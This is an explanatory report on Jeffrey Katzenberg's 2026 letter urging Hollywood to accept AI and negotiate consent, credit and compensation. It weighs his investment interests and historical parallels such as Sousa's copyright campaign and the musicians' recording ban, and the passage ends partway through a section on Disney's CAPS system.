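# Jeffrey Katzenberg's 2026 letter on AI and Hollywood

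## Who is Jeffrey Katzenberg, and what is his stake in AI?

Jeffrey Katzenberg (born 1950) is an American film executive and investor. He was chairman of Walt Disney Studios from 1984 to 1994, co-founded DreamWorks, headed DreamWorks Animation until Comcast bought it in 2016, and now invests in technology companies through his firm WndrCo. On 23 September 2026 he posted an essay on X titled "The World is Changing: AI For Creativity". *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance* (Knapp, 2026) described it as a lengthy letter about AI in Hollywood and Silicon Valley, and this report calls it "the letter". In it, Katzenberg tells the film industry that AI will stay and that artists should bargain over the terms of its use.

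Katzenberg has spent four decades making films, and he stands to make money if other filmmakers adopt AI. To understand how those facts bear on the letter, readers need some idea of what the technology does and what work it might replace.

### Generative AI, video models and the making of an animated film

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Its developers start with a neural network, which is a very long list of adjustable numbers, and a large collection of existing work. They hide or damage part of each example, have the network predict the missing part, and adjust the numbers to make the next prediction more accurate. A text model learns to predict the next word, while most image models learn to remove random speckle from a picture. A user can then give the image model pure speckle and a written description (the prompt), and the model removes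 the speckle step by step until a picture matching the description remains. The collection largely determines what a model can make, so much of the argument in Hollywood is about whose work went into it and whether developers asked permission or paid for it.

A video model does the same for moving pictures. It processes all the frames of a clip together so that a face or a coat stays the same throughout, which becomes harder and more expensive as the clip gets longer. In 2024 Runway charged about $0.60 to $1.20 for a clip of up to five seconds, according to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*. Users could also have the model repaint existing footage in another style while keeping the shapes and movements, and the studio Lionsgate arranged for Runway to tune a model on Lionsgate productions. By April 2026 the Californian company Utopai Studios was advertising three-minute clips at 4K resolution,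 with several shots in sequence and repeated rounds of editing. This still falls far short of what a feature requires. A feature may need more than a thousand shots of the same characters, and its director may need to change one gesture without altering the rest.

Writers draft the script for an animated feature, story artists draw it as storyboards, and editors cut the drawings together with temporary voices into a rough version of the whole film, which the director may redo several times. Meanwhile, visual development artists design the characters, places and colours, and actors record the voices. In computer animation, modellers then build each character in 3D, riggers add the controls that bend an elbow or raise an eyebrow, and surfacing artists add skin, fur and cloth. Layout artists place the camera. After that, animators make the characters move and act, shot by shot. Effects artists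 add water, smoke and blowing hair, and lighting artists light the scene. Banks of computers calculate the frames, a step called rendering, and compositors join the layers into the final image. Composers, sound designers and mixers finish the film.

In 2023, Katzenberg said an animated film took 500 artists five years to make and predicted that AI would soon cut that work by 90%, according to Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*. How many artists are affected depends on where in the process a studio uses AI. In August 2026, the AI studio Arcana Labs announced *The Furry Wild West*, a family feature that would use AI only at the animation stage. Other AI productions have used the technology throughout, as Cheng (2026) noted in *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature*. Arcana's approach leaves writing and design to people and puts animators'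 jobs most directly at risk. A production that uses AI from the first storyboard could do without people in almost every trade involved.

### Disney, DreamWorks and 3D

Katzenberg rose at Paramount Pictures under Michael Eisner and followed him to Disney in 1984. There he oversaw the animation revival that critics call the Disney Renaissance, which included *The Little Mermaid* (1989), *Beauty and the Beast* (1991), *Aladdin* (1992) and *The Lion King* (1994). Disney's artists drew these films by hand, but the studio was already colouring the drawings by computer by the early 1990s. In 1991 Disney signed a contract with a small company named Pixar for what became *Toy Story*, the first fully computer-animated feature.

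Katzenberg was already using that experience to explain AI in June 2025, when he spoke at an Axios conference in New York. *Hollywood Veteran Katzenberg on AI* (Kirsner, 2025) reports that he called hand-drawn animation "the heart and soul of the company" at Disney and compared the arrival of AI in business with the arrival of Pixar's methods. He added that if change is uncomfortable, irrelevance will be harder. The letter's best-known line, "To resist technology is to risk irrelevance", repeats a warning he had been giving for at least fifteen months.

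In 1994 Eisner declined to make Katzenberg president of Disney, and Katzenberg left. He founded DreamWorks SKG with the director Steven Spielberg and the music executive David Geffen. Pearl (2026), in *Founder of Quibi Posts 2,394-Word Essay on X*, counted the computer-animated films *Shrek*, *Madagascar* and *Kung Fu Panda* as a continuation of his winning streak. DreamWorks also made hand-drawn features, but gave them up after *Sinbad* lost a lot of money in 2003. So Katzenberg has been an employer who replaced one way of making films with another, with consequences for the artists who worked in the old way.

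His next technical cause was less successful. In 2007 DreamWorks Animation announced that from 2009 it would release all its films in stereoscopic 3D, in which special glasses deliver a slightly different image to each eye. Katzenberg became the format's chief promoter, touring the industry to urge cinemas to install the equipment and calling 3D the third great revolution in film, after sound and colour. The success of *Avatar* at the end of 2009 seemed to prove him right. Studios then rushed out cheap 3D conversions of films shot in 2D, which Katzenberg attacked as a way to drive audiences away, and the enthusiasm faded. Cinemas still charge more to see certain big films in 3D, but the format isn't regarded as comparable to sound. In the letter he compares AI to earlier shifts in film, of which Geo News' *Jeffrey Katzenberg says Hollywood must accept AI* (2026) lists synchronised sound,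 colour and computer animation.

Comcast paid about $3.8 billion for DreamWorks Animation in 2016. Katzenberg's share was roughly $400 million, according to Tubefilter (2017).

### Quibi

Around the time of that sale, he was already talking about short videos with television production values, Dotan and Lessin reported for the technology publication The Information. He had some reason for confidence, because DreamWorks Animation had bought the online video network AwesomenessTV in 2013, and Tubefilter later put its value at $650 million.

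The plan became a company called NewTV, later renamed Quibi, short for "quick bites". Katzenberg hired Meg Whitman, the former head of eBay and HP, to run it. *Jeffrey Katzenberg and Meg Whitman Raise $1 Billion* (Laursen, 2018) reports that by August 2018 he had raised $1 billion from investors including Disney, Warner Bros and Entertainment One. The total eventually reached about $1.75 billion. Quibi commissioned films and series with well-known actors and directors, cut them into episodes of ten minutes or less, and sold them by subscription to people who would watch on their phones in spare moments.

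Quibi opened on 6 April 2020, a few weeks into the first Covid lockdowns, when its intended customers had stopped commuting. In May Katzenberg blamed the pandemic for everything that had gone wrong. But other streaming services were gaining subscribers in those months, and some of Quibi's problems were of its own making. At first, subscribers could not watch it on a television or share clips with friends. It also had to compete with free short videos on TikTok and YouTube. In October he and Whitman announced the closure, and the service shut down on 1 December. Their farewell letter said that either the idea was not strong enough for a standalone service or the timing was bad, and conceded that they would never know which. In the 2026 letter, Katzenberg jokingly offers Quibi ("take Quibi, for one!") as an example of not having all the answers.

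Katzenberg has a mixed record of forecasting technology and audiences. He saw early what computer animation would do, but he overrated 3D, and with Quibi he badly misjudged what people wanted to watch on their phones. He and most of the big studios had backed Quibi with an enormous sum.

### WndrCo and its AI investments

Katzenberg started WndrCo with Ann Daly, the former president of DreamWorks Animation, and Sujay Jaswa, a venture capitalist and former Dropbox executive. By January 2017 the firm had raised about $600 million of the $750 million it wanted, according to Tubefilter. Laursen reported that it had the full amount by August 2018, not including Quibi's $1 billion. WndrCo developed Quibi and has since become mainly an investor in other people's companies. In Masters of Scale's *The power of storytelling in VCs*, the host introduces Katzenberg as the firm's founding partner.

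A firm like WndrCo buys shares in young companies, largely with outside investors' money. Most of those companies fail or stagnate, but when one succeeds and is sold or goes public, the firm's partners normally keep part of the profit. Katzenberg therefore gains if the companies WndrCo holds shares in grow. At least four of them sell AI tools for film and video or make films with AI.

His best-documented stake in AI is in Creatify, which makes video advertisements with AI. WndrCo and Kindred Ventures led a $15.5 million funding round in June 2025, according to QOSHE's *Jeffrey Katzenberg bets big on AI video ads* (2025), bringing the company's total funding to $23 million. Creatify's annual subscription revenue had reached $9 million eighteen months after its launch. Katzenberg also joined its board, which ties him more closely to the company than shares alone, since a director has a legal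 duty to look after its interests.

Cartwheel is closer to his old trade. It develops AI tools for animating 3D characters, the central job in making a computer-animated film. Lang (2026) reported on the letter in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*, noting that WndrCo backs Cartwheel and linking to earlier coverage of a $10 million funding round.

TrueShort makes AI films for phones and cuts them into vertical episodes of one to three minutes, starting with true crime. In May 2026 it raised $12 million from WndrCo, Khosla Ventures and others, according to technewsforg33ks' *Khosla Ventures, Jeffrey Katzenberg, and others are investing $12 million* (2026). The idea resembles Quibi's, except that Quibi paid Hollywood prices for its episodes instead of making them with AI.

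Reactor, a San Francisco company, raised the largest round, $59 million from WndrCo and others, as Variety's *Real-Time AI Video Startup Reactor, Founded by Ex-Apple Engineers, Raises $59 Million* (2026) reported on 28 May. Its founders, Alberto Taiuti and Bryce Schmidtchen, were technical leads on Apple's Vision Pro headset, according to Spangler's *AI Video Startup Reactor Raises $59M From Katzenberg and Others*. Most video models work in batches. The user writes a prompt, waits for a finished clip, and must start again if they dislike it. Reactor's founders say their system produces the video as the user watches. If it works well enough for film, a director could steer a shot while it is running, much as on a set.

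The four rounds total $96.5 million from all investors, and WndrCo supplied at most part of that. These investments look modest next to Katzenberg's payout of roughly $400 million from DreamWorks Animation, but they were not his only stake in AI. In September 2026 he was also preparing a business of his own.

### The video-model company and the animation studio

Two weeks before the letter, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Katzenberg was helping to found a company that would train its own video models and try to win over film-makers. The founders had been talking to potential investors. Sina's *Jeffrey Katzenberg与前Sora负责人计划创办AI视频初创公司* (2026), a Chinese item relaying the news, dates the report to 9 September and identifies the partner as Bill Peebles.

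Peebles led the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video model and app. He said in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, that he had studied video generation as an undergraduate and at Berkeley, and had worked on Sora from his first day at OpenAI. For a while Sora looked like Hollywood's main route into AI video. In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and licensed more than 200 of its characters for use in the app. Three months later OpenAI shut Sora down, and Disney reportedly withdrew from the deal (VideoWeek, 2026). Tech Brew's *OpenAI gives up on Hollywood dreams* attributed the closure to OpenAI's wish to drop "side quests" and focus on business customers and coding.

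The closure made room for a newcomer and freed one of the few people who had built a leading video model. It is also a warning to investors, because one of the richest AI companies in the world had a famous video product and a contract with Disney, yet decided its money was better spent elsewhere.

On 25 September, two days after the letter, Katzenberg told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that he planned a new animation studio to make quality films and television programmes with AI. He had been following generative AI closely for eight months. He said it was time for artists and storytellers "to actually seize the day", and that if costs came down, more films would get made and there would be more jobs. He had made the same argument in the letter as advice to the industry, and was now using it to make the case for his own business.

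Published reports don't make clear whether the company and the studio are the same venture. The company would build a tool and seek film-makers as customers, while the studio would make films and shows. One firm can do both, as Utopai Studios does by developing its own video system and using it on film and television projects. A later item in The Information, *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* (23 October), describes the venture with the former Sora head as "a new AI film company". That wording fits a studio better than a seller of software, but it is only a phrase in a summary and so is weak evidence. A single venture seems somewhat more likely than two, since the same man was planning both in the same month, but this is a guess.

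Little is also known about what has happened since. In the October item, Katzenberg and his partner were still "teaming up" to launch the company, so it had not yet opened for business by then, but nothing in the item suggested that the plan had been dropped.

### What the interest is worth as evidence

Katzenberg did not hide his position. He posted the letter from @jeffreykWNDR, an account that carries his firm's name, and it opens with a technology founder showing him an AI-generated scene in his Silicon Valley office. But a reader who knows him only for *The Lion King* and *Shrek* would miss that when he tells Hollywood to stop resisting AI, he is addressing future customers of companies he partly owns and perhaps future staff of his studio.

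Katzenberg's stake in AI is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. Whether AI has made animation cheaper depends on budgets and crew lists, which his investments don't change. Animators who want AI kept out of their studios also have a financial interest, since their wages are at risk, and that doesn't refute their arguments either.

Katzenberg's stake in AI matters most when there is only his word for a claim. In December 2024, for instance, he said at a *Fortune* conference that top writers and showrunners were finding AI "amazing" and "inspiring", as Del Rey reported in *DreamWorks cofounder Jeffrey Katzenberg says top Hollywood writers and showrunners are welcoming* (2024). They may have been, but an investor in AI tools hears mostly from people who are curious about them and has little reason to pass on complaints. His forecasts deserve the same caution, while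 his claims about the history of film and of copyright need much less because anyone can look them up.

The dates are slight evidence against the idea that Katzenberg's financial stake explains his opinion of AI. He made his forecast about animation costs in 2023, before the 2025 and 2026 funding rounds described above, so he may have invested because he already believed in the technology. This suggests he is sincere, but not necessarily that he is right, since he appeared just as sincere about Quibi, which failed.

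One part of the letter may run against Katzenberg's interest. He urges artists to demand consent, credit and compensation, and a company that trains its own video model would have to ask permission and pay. Moonvalley, which trains video models on licensed material, raised new capital in July 2025 partly to enlarge its licensed library. Its chief scientist, Mateusz Malinowski, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that such models can match the quality film-makers need. If Katzenberg's company also licenses its training material, strict terms would hurt competitors that use unlicensed films more than they hurt him. If it trains on films without permission, he is encouraging artists to demand payment from his own company.

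## What does the letter argue?

Katzenberg published the letter on a Wednesday morning as a single post on X. Geo News counted 2,377 words and Pearl counted 2,394. Lang called X "a curious platform if the medium is as important as the message".

Geo News also credits Katzenberg with a companion piece in the trade publication TheWrap, probably by mistake. According to Geo News, he wrote there that his years in Silicon Valley and his ties to Hollywood gave him "a responsibility to speak honestly to both". TheWrap ran a news report and an interview about him that week, both by its own journalists, and the interview came out after the Geo News item. Geo News most likely mistook the news report, which quotes the letter at length, for an article by Katzenberg. If so, the quote comes from the letter.

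English-language reporters quoted excerpts from the letter. The fullest outline is in 진 (2026), *AI 거부하면 코닥 꼴 난다"…'슈렉·쿵푸팬더' 만든 드림웍스 창업자가 바라본 AI*, an article for the Korean site AI Post. The article paraphrases Katzenberg in Korean, so it is a guide to his points and their order but not to his wording.

### The letter in order

Katzenberg begins with an AI-made scene that a technology founder showed him "a few months ago". The scene, which he calls "fully realized, beautifully lit, well-composed", reminded him of the first time he saw *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's two-minute 1986 film about two desk lamps that behave like a parent and child. Most computer animation at the time was made to demonstrate software, and *Luxo Jr.* showed that a computer-made object could seem to have feelings. *Toy Story* followed nine years later. The comparison implies that AI video is at a similar point, impressive in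 a short clip and on its way to being used to make features.

Later, an artist Katzenberg had known for decades asked him whether a similar video meant the end of her profession. He told her, "Certainly not." This answer is firmer than the rest of the letter supports, because he goes on to describe one group of artists whose jobs did end.

Katzenberg then says he deeply understands artists' fear of AI. He has spent countless hours in animation studios, watching people rebuild "a single second of film for the tenth time", as Knapp quotes him. He attributes Hollywood's pushback to people "who are deeply passionate about their craft". He also recalls his 2023 forecast of a 90% cut within three years, which 진 notes angered the industry, and he stands by it. He offers the studio memory as proof of sympathy, but an animator could read it as a description of the job she is about to lose, because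 rebuilding a second of film for the tenth time is just the kind of labour that a 90% cut would remove.

Katzenberg then warns that "To resist technology is to risk irrelevance." By 진's account, he says Kodak and Blockbuster fell because they resisted new technology, while Apple and Netflix embraced it and prospered. All four examples are companies, which may lose customers to a rival if they turn down a new technology, but workers can lose their jobs to a technology even if they accept it.

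Katzenberg's model for responding to new technology is John Philip Sousa, the American composer of marches. In 1906 Sousa attacked recorded music as a menace. Katzenberg writes that Sousa's campaign helped create the Copyright Act of 1909, and that Sousa did not stop the technology but "changed the terms under which it could use his work".

When cinemas installed recorded sound, they no longer needed orchestras to accompany films. Katzenberg concedes that the musicians had judged the danger correctly: "They were right. Those pit jobs did not come back." He also acknowledges that artists lost their places when DreamWorks stopped making hand-drawn features. He weighs these losses against what sound made possible, including the film musical, the modern score and sound design. The result, he says, was "an art form vastly larger than the one it disrupted".

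Katzenberg gives a further example from Disney. The studio's artists used to hand-paint some 125,000 cels, transparent sheets that each carry one drawing of a character. Despite strong objections, Disney then moved to CAPS, a computer system it had developed with Pixar. Katzenberg credits the move for *The Little Mermaid*, *Beauty and the Beast* and *The Lion King*, although Disney's painters still coloured nearly all of *The Little Mermaid* by hand.

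Katzenberg then moves from history to what AI can and can't do. He asked a chatbot to explain the difference between reasoning and creating, and writes that the answer "changed how I think about almost everything happening in this industry". In 진's summary, AI can only reason, which means evaluating and improving on what already exists. When it makes art, it imitates statistical patterns. Creating starts from nothing and draws on empathy, devotion, accident and intuition. Katzenberg writes that human creativity "takes a blank page and conjures a single right answer where there was none". In 진's version, the creator finds endless answers on the blank page, which is nearly the opposite and a good reason not to rely on the paraphrase for detail.

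This part of the letter also mentions Thomas Edison and Charlie Chaplin. 진 interprets this to mean that engineers such as Edison invented the technology of film, and artists such as Chaplin made people care about it. Geo News interpreted them as examples of technological change that the industry had survived. 진's reading fits the surrounding argument better.

Pearl dismissed all of this and doubted that anyone except Katzenberg had ever confused reasoning with creating. It is odd to learn the limits of AI from a chatbot, but the distinction has a practical purpose in the letter. If a studio could get a good story from a model alone, the writers and artists Katzenberg is advising would have little to bargain with. His advice therefore depends on the disputed claim that AI cannot create.

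"Hollywood needs to accept that AI is not going away," Katzenberg writes. He argues that people trying to make it disappear could have put that energy into "deciding the terms on which it will exist. And the terms are everything." According to 진, he wants AI developers to ask artists for consent before using their work, pay them for it, and credit their contribution. He also wants developers to involve artists from the time they start designing a model. Most other reports left out this last demand, though it would change the most about how AI companies work, since asking permission to use a finished drawing gives the artist no influence over the tool. Press accounts mention no prices or means of enforcement, though Hollywood's guild contracts already deal with some of these matters.

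Katzenberg also addresses the AI companies. In 진's paraphrase, he says that northern California has the tools and southern California has the creative spirit that has held audiences around the world. He argues that even a very powerful model cannot produce a story worth telling without human taste and imagination. Allard (2026), in *L'IA va-t-elle détruire Hollywood ?*, an article for the French site Numerama, reads Katzenberg as telling Hollywood to accept generative AI and negotiate the conditions, and telling Silicon Valley to remember that it needs creators. The two messages depend on each other, because artists can bargain only if the AI companies have a reason to make a deal.

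Katzenberg expects growth once the two sides have agreed on terms. As costs fall, "more films will get made, not fewer", studios will take more risks, and there will be "more seats at the table" and new forms of storytelling. "More seats" could mean more paid jobs, or only that more people will be able to make films, perhaps alone and without pay. In the letter, he treats lower costs as certain but doesn't explicitly promise jobs. He did promise them in his interview with Waxman two days later, but only if costs came down.

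Katzenberg says twice in the letter that he doesn't have all the answers. He insists that AI is here to stay, but he also writes, "How we come through this is a choice." He means that Hollywood can choose the terms, though not whether the technology exists.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Katzenberg mixes stories, history and advice, and some of his assumptions stay in the background. His reasoning can be set out like this:

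1. Sound, colour and computer animation cost some people their work, and film grew larger after each of them. (Fact)
2. Sousa could not stop recorded music, but he won composers better terms. (Fact)
3. Companies that reject a new technology tend to lose out to companies that adopt it. (Fact)
4. AI can reason about existing material but cannot create, so good films will go on needing human artists. (Fact about today's models, forecast about later ones)
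5. AI will stay, whatever Hollywood does. (Forecast)
6. AI will make films much cheaper to produce. (Forecast)
7. Cheaper production will lead to more films, bolder studios and more openings for people. (Forecast)
8. Effort that artists put into getting rid of AI is effort they can't put into bargaining. (Fact)
9. Artists ought to have consent, credit and compensation when AI developers use their work. (What ought to be done)

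Conclusion: Hollywood ought to stop trying to make AI disappear and bargain over the terms of its use, and Silicon Valley ought to agree to fair terms. (What ought to be done)

The advice to Hollywood depends mainly on premises 5, 8 and 9. The historical examples are meant to support premise 5, and premise 4 explains why artists would have any leverage. Premises 6 and 7 make the future sound more attractive, but the advice doesn't depend on them. If AI halved the number of animation jobs and no extra films appeared, animators would need good terms even more than in Katzenberg's happy version. Refuting the forecast of more films would therefore undermine the letter's optimism but not its main recommendation.

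Premises 4 and 6 conflict somewhat. If AI can't create, and creating is what matters in a film, then a 90% saving has to come from work that Katzenberg doesn't consider creative. He must think that most of the labour in an animated feature is carrying out decisions somebody has already made. That may be true of some of the modelling and rendering. But an animator who decides how long a character hesitates before answering is making a choice about the story, and she would probably call that creative work. Katzenberg could reply that AI will handle the execution and leave such choices to animators. The studio would then still need animators for their judgement, though possibly far fewer of them.

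Premise 8 is the weakest of the nine. It treats opposition and bargaining as competing uses of the same limited energy, but in labour disputes opposition is often a means of bargaining. Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and limits on AI were among their gains. A guild that announces in advance that it will accept AI regardless gives up much of its bargaining power. A sounder version of the premise is that a campaign that aims only at abolition will turn down deals worth having. Katzenberg largely assumes, without arguing for it, that Hollywood's opponents of AI are running such a campaign.

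### Two meanings of "resist"

Katzenberg warns Hollywood against refusing AI and recommends that it bargain instead. Refusing might mean declining to use AI, keeping it out of a production or trying to have it banned. Bargaining means accepting that AI will exist and fighting over who may use it, on whose work, and for how much money. The phrase "to resist technology" in his slogan covers both, so the slogan alone sounds like advice to give in. He can't mean that, because in the passage on Sousa he admires what Sousa got from a long and public fight.

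Sousa's case also shows that refusal and bargaining are hard to separate. He began by condemning the machines themselves rather than asking for royalties, and his hostility was part of the pressure that led to a new law. The law gave composers a fee for recordings but no lasting right to forbid them, which was less than the consent Katzenberg now wants for artists.

Pearl makes a related objection to Katzenberg's statement that the pit musicians "were not Luddites", which uses the word in its everyday sense of people who hate machines. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. Pearl points out that they too were desperately poor, and that they fought a precise campaign that spared machines and people that did them no harm. If so, they objected only to particular uses of machinery, which is closer to the bargaining Katzenberg recommends than to the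 blind refusal he has in mind.

Katzenberg's demand for consent means he can't consistently oppose all refusal of AI, because consent only means something if a person can say no. An illustrator who won't let a developer train a model on her drawings is refusing AI in one respect, and his terms would protect her. If most illustrators did the same, the developer would have to do without their work or offer more for it. He directly criticises the attempt to make AI disappear, that is, to stop everyone from using it.

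People can refuse some uses of AI without trying to abolish it. A director may keep AI out of her own films without caring what other directors do. A guild may accept AI for cleaning up sound but bar it from replacing an actor's voice. Katzenberg's reasoning about Sousa implies that the guild is bargaining over terms, while his reasoning about Kodak might imply that the director is risking irrelevance. The slogan doesn't help tell such cases apart, though they are the ones a studio or guild is most likely to face.

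### Earlier versions of the warning

Katzenberg had been working towards this argument for several years. According to Cartoon Brew, in 2023 he called AI "a new paintbrush or a new camera", placing it in a line of tools that ran from the pen to the paintbrush, the printing press, the still camera and the movie camera. He also said that he knew of no industry that AI would affect more than media and entertainment. The paintbrush comparison is gentler than the history in the 2026 letter, where he was willing to discuss a technology that put an orchestra out of work.

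Katzenberg had already linked resistance to change with irrelevance by his Axios talk of June 2025, when he said, in the line Kirsner put in the headline, "If change is uncomfortable, irrelevance is going to be harder." This is difficult to disagree with, because he conceded that change hurts and said only that irrelevance would be worse. Plenty of people adopt a new tool while disliking it. The 2026 slogan is a much stronger claim, because it says that resisting leads to irrelevance, and people sometimes have good reasons to resist.

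The audience had also changed. The 2025 talk was about AI in business, and the executives listening would mostly have been deciding whether to adopt AI. The obvious risk of declining was that a competitor would adopt it. Many readers of the 2026 letter would have been people whose employers were making that decision for them. They had reason to ask what they would get in return, and the terms are Katzenberg's answer.

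### How the press summarised it

The first headlines focused on the letter's warning. On the day of the letter, TheWrap's headline was that Katzenberg "Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance", with his sympathetic line about passionate craftspeople directly underneath. Gizmodo used "AI is Not Going Away" and introduced him as the founder of Quibi. In the article, Pearl summarized the letter as claiming that resistance is futile and that the industry must embrace AI "or else". Pearl quotes the sentence about Sousa changing the terms but doesn't mention consent, credit or pay. Geo News covered both parts of the argument, with a main headline about Hollywood having to accept AI and a second about setting terms for it.

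Two days after the letter appeared, Cartoon Brew, which covers the animation business, came closest to its conclusion with the headline "Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Artists Should Fight for AI Terms, Not Against AI". The same day, AI Post told Korean readers that anyone who rejects AI will end up like Kodak, and mentioned fair terms in smaller type. Numerama asked in its headline whether AI would destroy Hollywood, and credited Katzenberg with reviving both Disney and Pixar, which overstates his role at Pixar.

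Cartoon Brew's headline summarises Katzenberg's position better than TheWrap's, because he said that "the terms are everything". TheWrap's headline could suggest that he told artists to surrender. Cartoon Brew's word "fight" is stronger than his "deciding", though, and could make him sound like a union organiser. Lang was also more critical than the headline suggests. He wrote that Katzenberg explained little about how the promised growth would turn into work, and that the letter left questions about displaced jobs mostly unanswered.

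## Do the historical examples support the letter?

Katzenberg uses history to argue that Hollywood can't stop AI and that artists do better by bargaining over a new technology than by resisting it. His examples make a good case that inventions like recorded sound don't go away, but a weaker one against resistance, because the composers and musicians who won payment for recordings had to fight for it.

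### Sousa and the two-cent royalty

When Sousa attacked "mechanical music" in 1906, he meant phonographs and player pianos. A player piano plays itself from a roll of perforated paper. American composers earned money from sheet music but nothing from rolls or records. Warfield (2009) explains in *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”* why Sousa had particular reason to worry. Amateurs bought his marches as sheet music, learned them at home and then paid to hear his band, while people who had enjoyed a concert went home and bought the sheet music. A family content to listen to a machine might buy neither sheet music nor concert tickets.

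Sousa (1906) predicted in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* that amateur players and their teachers would disappear, and wondered whether the national chest would shrink once people stopped singing. But he also admitted a personal interest, and called the lack of payment "the immediate occasion of the present article", since Congress was considering a new copyright bill. Warfield treats the essay as lobbying. Sousa had testified for the bill that June without winning over the press, so he took his case to the public.

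Sousa's opponents pointed out that his own band made records. It made about 1,770, though he conducted at only three of the sessions. As a young man, he had also arranged and conducted *H.M.S. Pinafore* for an American company that did not pay the opera's composer, Arthur Sullivan, which American law then allowed. Sousa raised the alarm to get money from the companies that made the machines, not simply because he opposed the machines themselves.

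In February 1908, the Supreme Court ruled against composers in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*. White-Smith, a music publisher, had sued Apollo for selling piano rolls of two of the publisher's songs. Justice Day (1908) noted that American factories had made at least a million rolls in 1902, but he defined a copy of a piece of music as a written or printed record "in intelligible notation". Even the people who made the rolls couldn't read them as music, so the rolls weren't copies and Apollo owed nothing. Day accepted that manufacturers might be getting the music for free, but left that problem to Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reluctantly agreed with the ruling and thought the law might be too narrow.

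A year later, the U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) gave composers control over the first recording of a piece. Once a composer had allowed a recording, or knowingly let one go ahead, anyone else could record the piece without asking, for a royalty of two cents on each roll or record manufactured. Lawyers call this a compulsory licence, because the owner has to accept a set fee and can't refuse permission.

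In *Statement of Marybeth Peters* (2004), the then head of the US Copyright Office told Congress that the lawmakers of 1909 had feared a monopoly, because one rich company might buy up all the recording rights if composers could sell them exclusively. People already suspected Aeolian, a leading maker of player pianos, of planning this. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* raises the possibility that the White-Smith lawsuit was a test case in which Aeolian had an interest and the defendant was willing.

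Composers therefore gained payment and gave up the power to refuse later recordings. The Act covered only music published after it took effect, so Sousa's most famous march, *The Stars and Stripes Forever* (1897), earned him no royalty on records. Composers also had to file a notice with the Copyright Office when they allowed a recording, and those who forgot couldn't sue over it. The two-cent rate lasted until 1978, while American consumer prices rose about sevenfold. In theory composers could negotiate a higher rate, but record companies had no reason to pay more than the law required, and Peters explains that the two-cent rate acted as a ceiling.

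Sousa came to resent compulsory licensing, and in 1924 he complained to a congressional committee that it had cost him money. But he had accepted the machines themselves. He had met Thomas Edison a year earlier, and he praised the phonograph for doing more than anything else to promote good taste in music. The industry got used to the licence. When the Copyright Office proposed ending it in 1961, publishers and composers were among those who wanted to keep it.

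Katzenberg's account of Sousa is mostly accurate. He says the campaign "helped create" the 1909 Act, and Warfield agrees that pressure in the press mattered, along with Holmes's opinion and well-timed lobbying by the songwriter Charles K. Harris. The example fits the letter's demand for consent less well. Sousa wanted the power to refuse, and hinted that with it his name might appear less often in the record catalogues. If Congress made the same deal for AI, developers could train on any published drawing for a fixed fee, even if the illustrator objected.

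### The cinema orchestras and the recording ban

Around 22,000 musicians accompanied silent films in American cinemas in the mid-1920s. Large city cinemas had full orchestras, and small ones had a pianist or an organist. *The Jazz Singer* opened in October 1927, and most cinemas installed sound equipment within a few years. By the mid-1930s, fewer than 5,000 of the musicians were left. The Depression closed some theatres as well, but sound caused most of the job losses. According to 진's summary, the letter puts the losses in the tens of thousands, which is a little high but not misleading.

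Sound also created some work for musicians, mostly in Hollywood. Studios there needed only a few hundred players to record film scores, since one recording served every cinema in the country. The gains that Katzenberg sets against the lost pit jobs went largely to people such as composers, sound engineers and audiences, rather than to the musicians who had lost those jobs.

The American Federation of Musicians, the players' union, tried to save the orchestras by turning the public against "canned music". It founded the Music Defense League and spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements around 1930. Some showed a robot playing an instrument, and readers could send in a coupon to support live music. Audiences preferred the talkies, and the campaign failed. This is the kind of resistance Katzenberg warns against. The union wanted to make a popular technology disappear, and it had nothing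 cinema owners needed, because they were happy to do without an orchestra.

Twelve years later the same union tried a recording strike instead. By then radio stations and jukeboxes were playing records in place of live bands, and the union's president, James Petrillo, wanted the record companies to pay for the work his members were losing. On 1 August 1942 union members stopped making commercial records. They held out for more than two years during the Second World War, despite an order from the National War Labor Board and a personal appeal from President Roosevelt. Decca conceded in September 1943, and Columbia and RCA Victor in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay a union fund a royalty on each record sold, and the fund hired musicians to give free public concerts.

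The ban is a clear case of resistance that secured terms, because the musicians refused to work with a technology until the companies that profited from it paid them. None of the press reports on the letter mentions the ban, though it is what the musicians Katzenberg praises did next. He could fairly reply that Petrillo was bargaining, since he wanted payment and ended the ban when he got it, but Katzenberg would then be conceding that refusing to use a technology can be a good way to bargain over it.

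The union's victory came with losses. Singers, whom it mostly didn't represent, kept recording without instruments during the ban, which helped make them bigger stars than the bandleaders who had employed them. The pit jobs didn't come back. Congress was angry enough at Petrillo to outlaw union-controlled funds of this kind in 1947, and the union needed a second recording ban in 1948 to get a replacement fund under an independent trustee.

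Musicians had more leverage in 1942 than in 1930, and that had a lot to do with the different results. Cinema owners could dismiss their orchestras and lose nothing, but record companies needed new songs because their customers tired of the old ones. The companies held out as long as they did by releasing recordings they had stockpiled before the ban and reissuing older ones.

### From painted cels to computer animation

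Before Disney adopted the CAPS computer system, its animators drew on paper, and other workers copied each drawing onto a cel, by hand or, later, by photocopying. Painters then filled in the colours on the back. Camera operators laid the cels over a painted background and photographed them one frame at a time. With CAPS, workers scanned the drawings and coloured them on a screen, and the computer combined the layers and recorded the frames onto film.

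The University of Oxford business case study *To Infinity and Beyond* describes CAPS as Pixar's first big sale, in 1986. Disney tried CAPS on the final scene of *The Little Mermaid*, liked the results and soon used it for all its feature animation. The case study credits CAPS with the stampede in *The Lion King*, which it says would have been impossible with cels.

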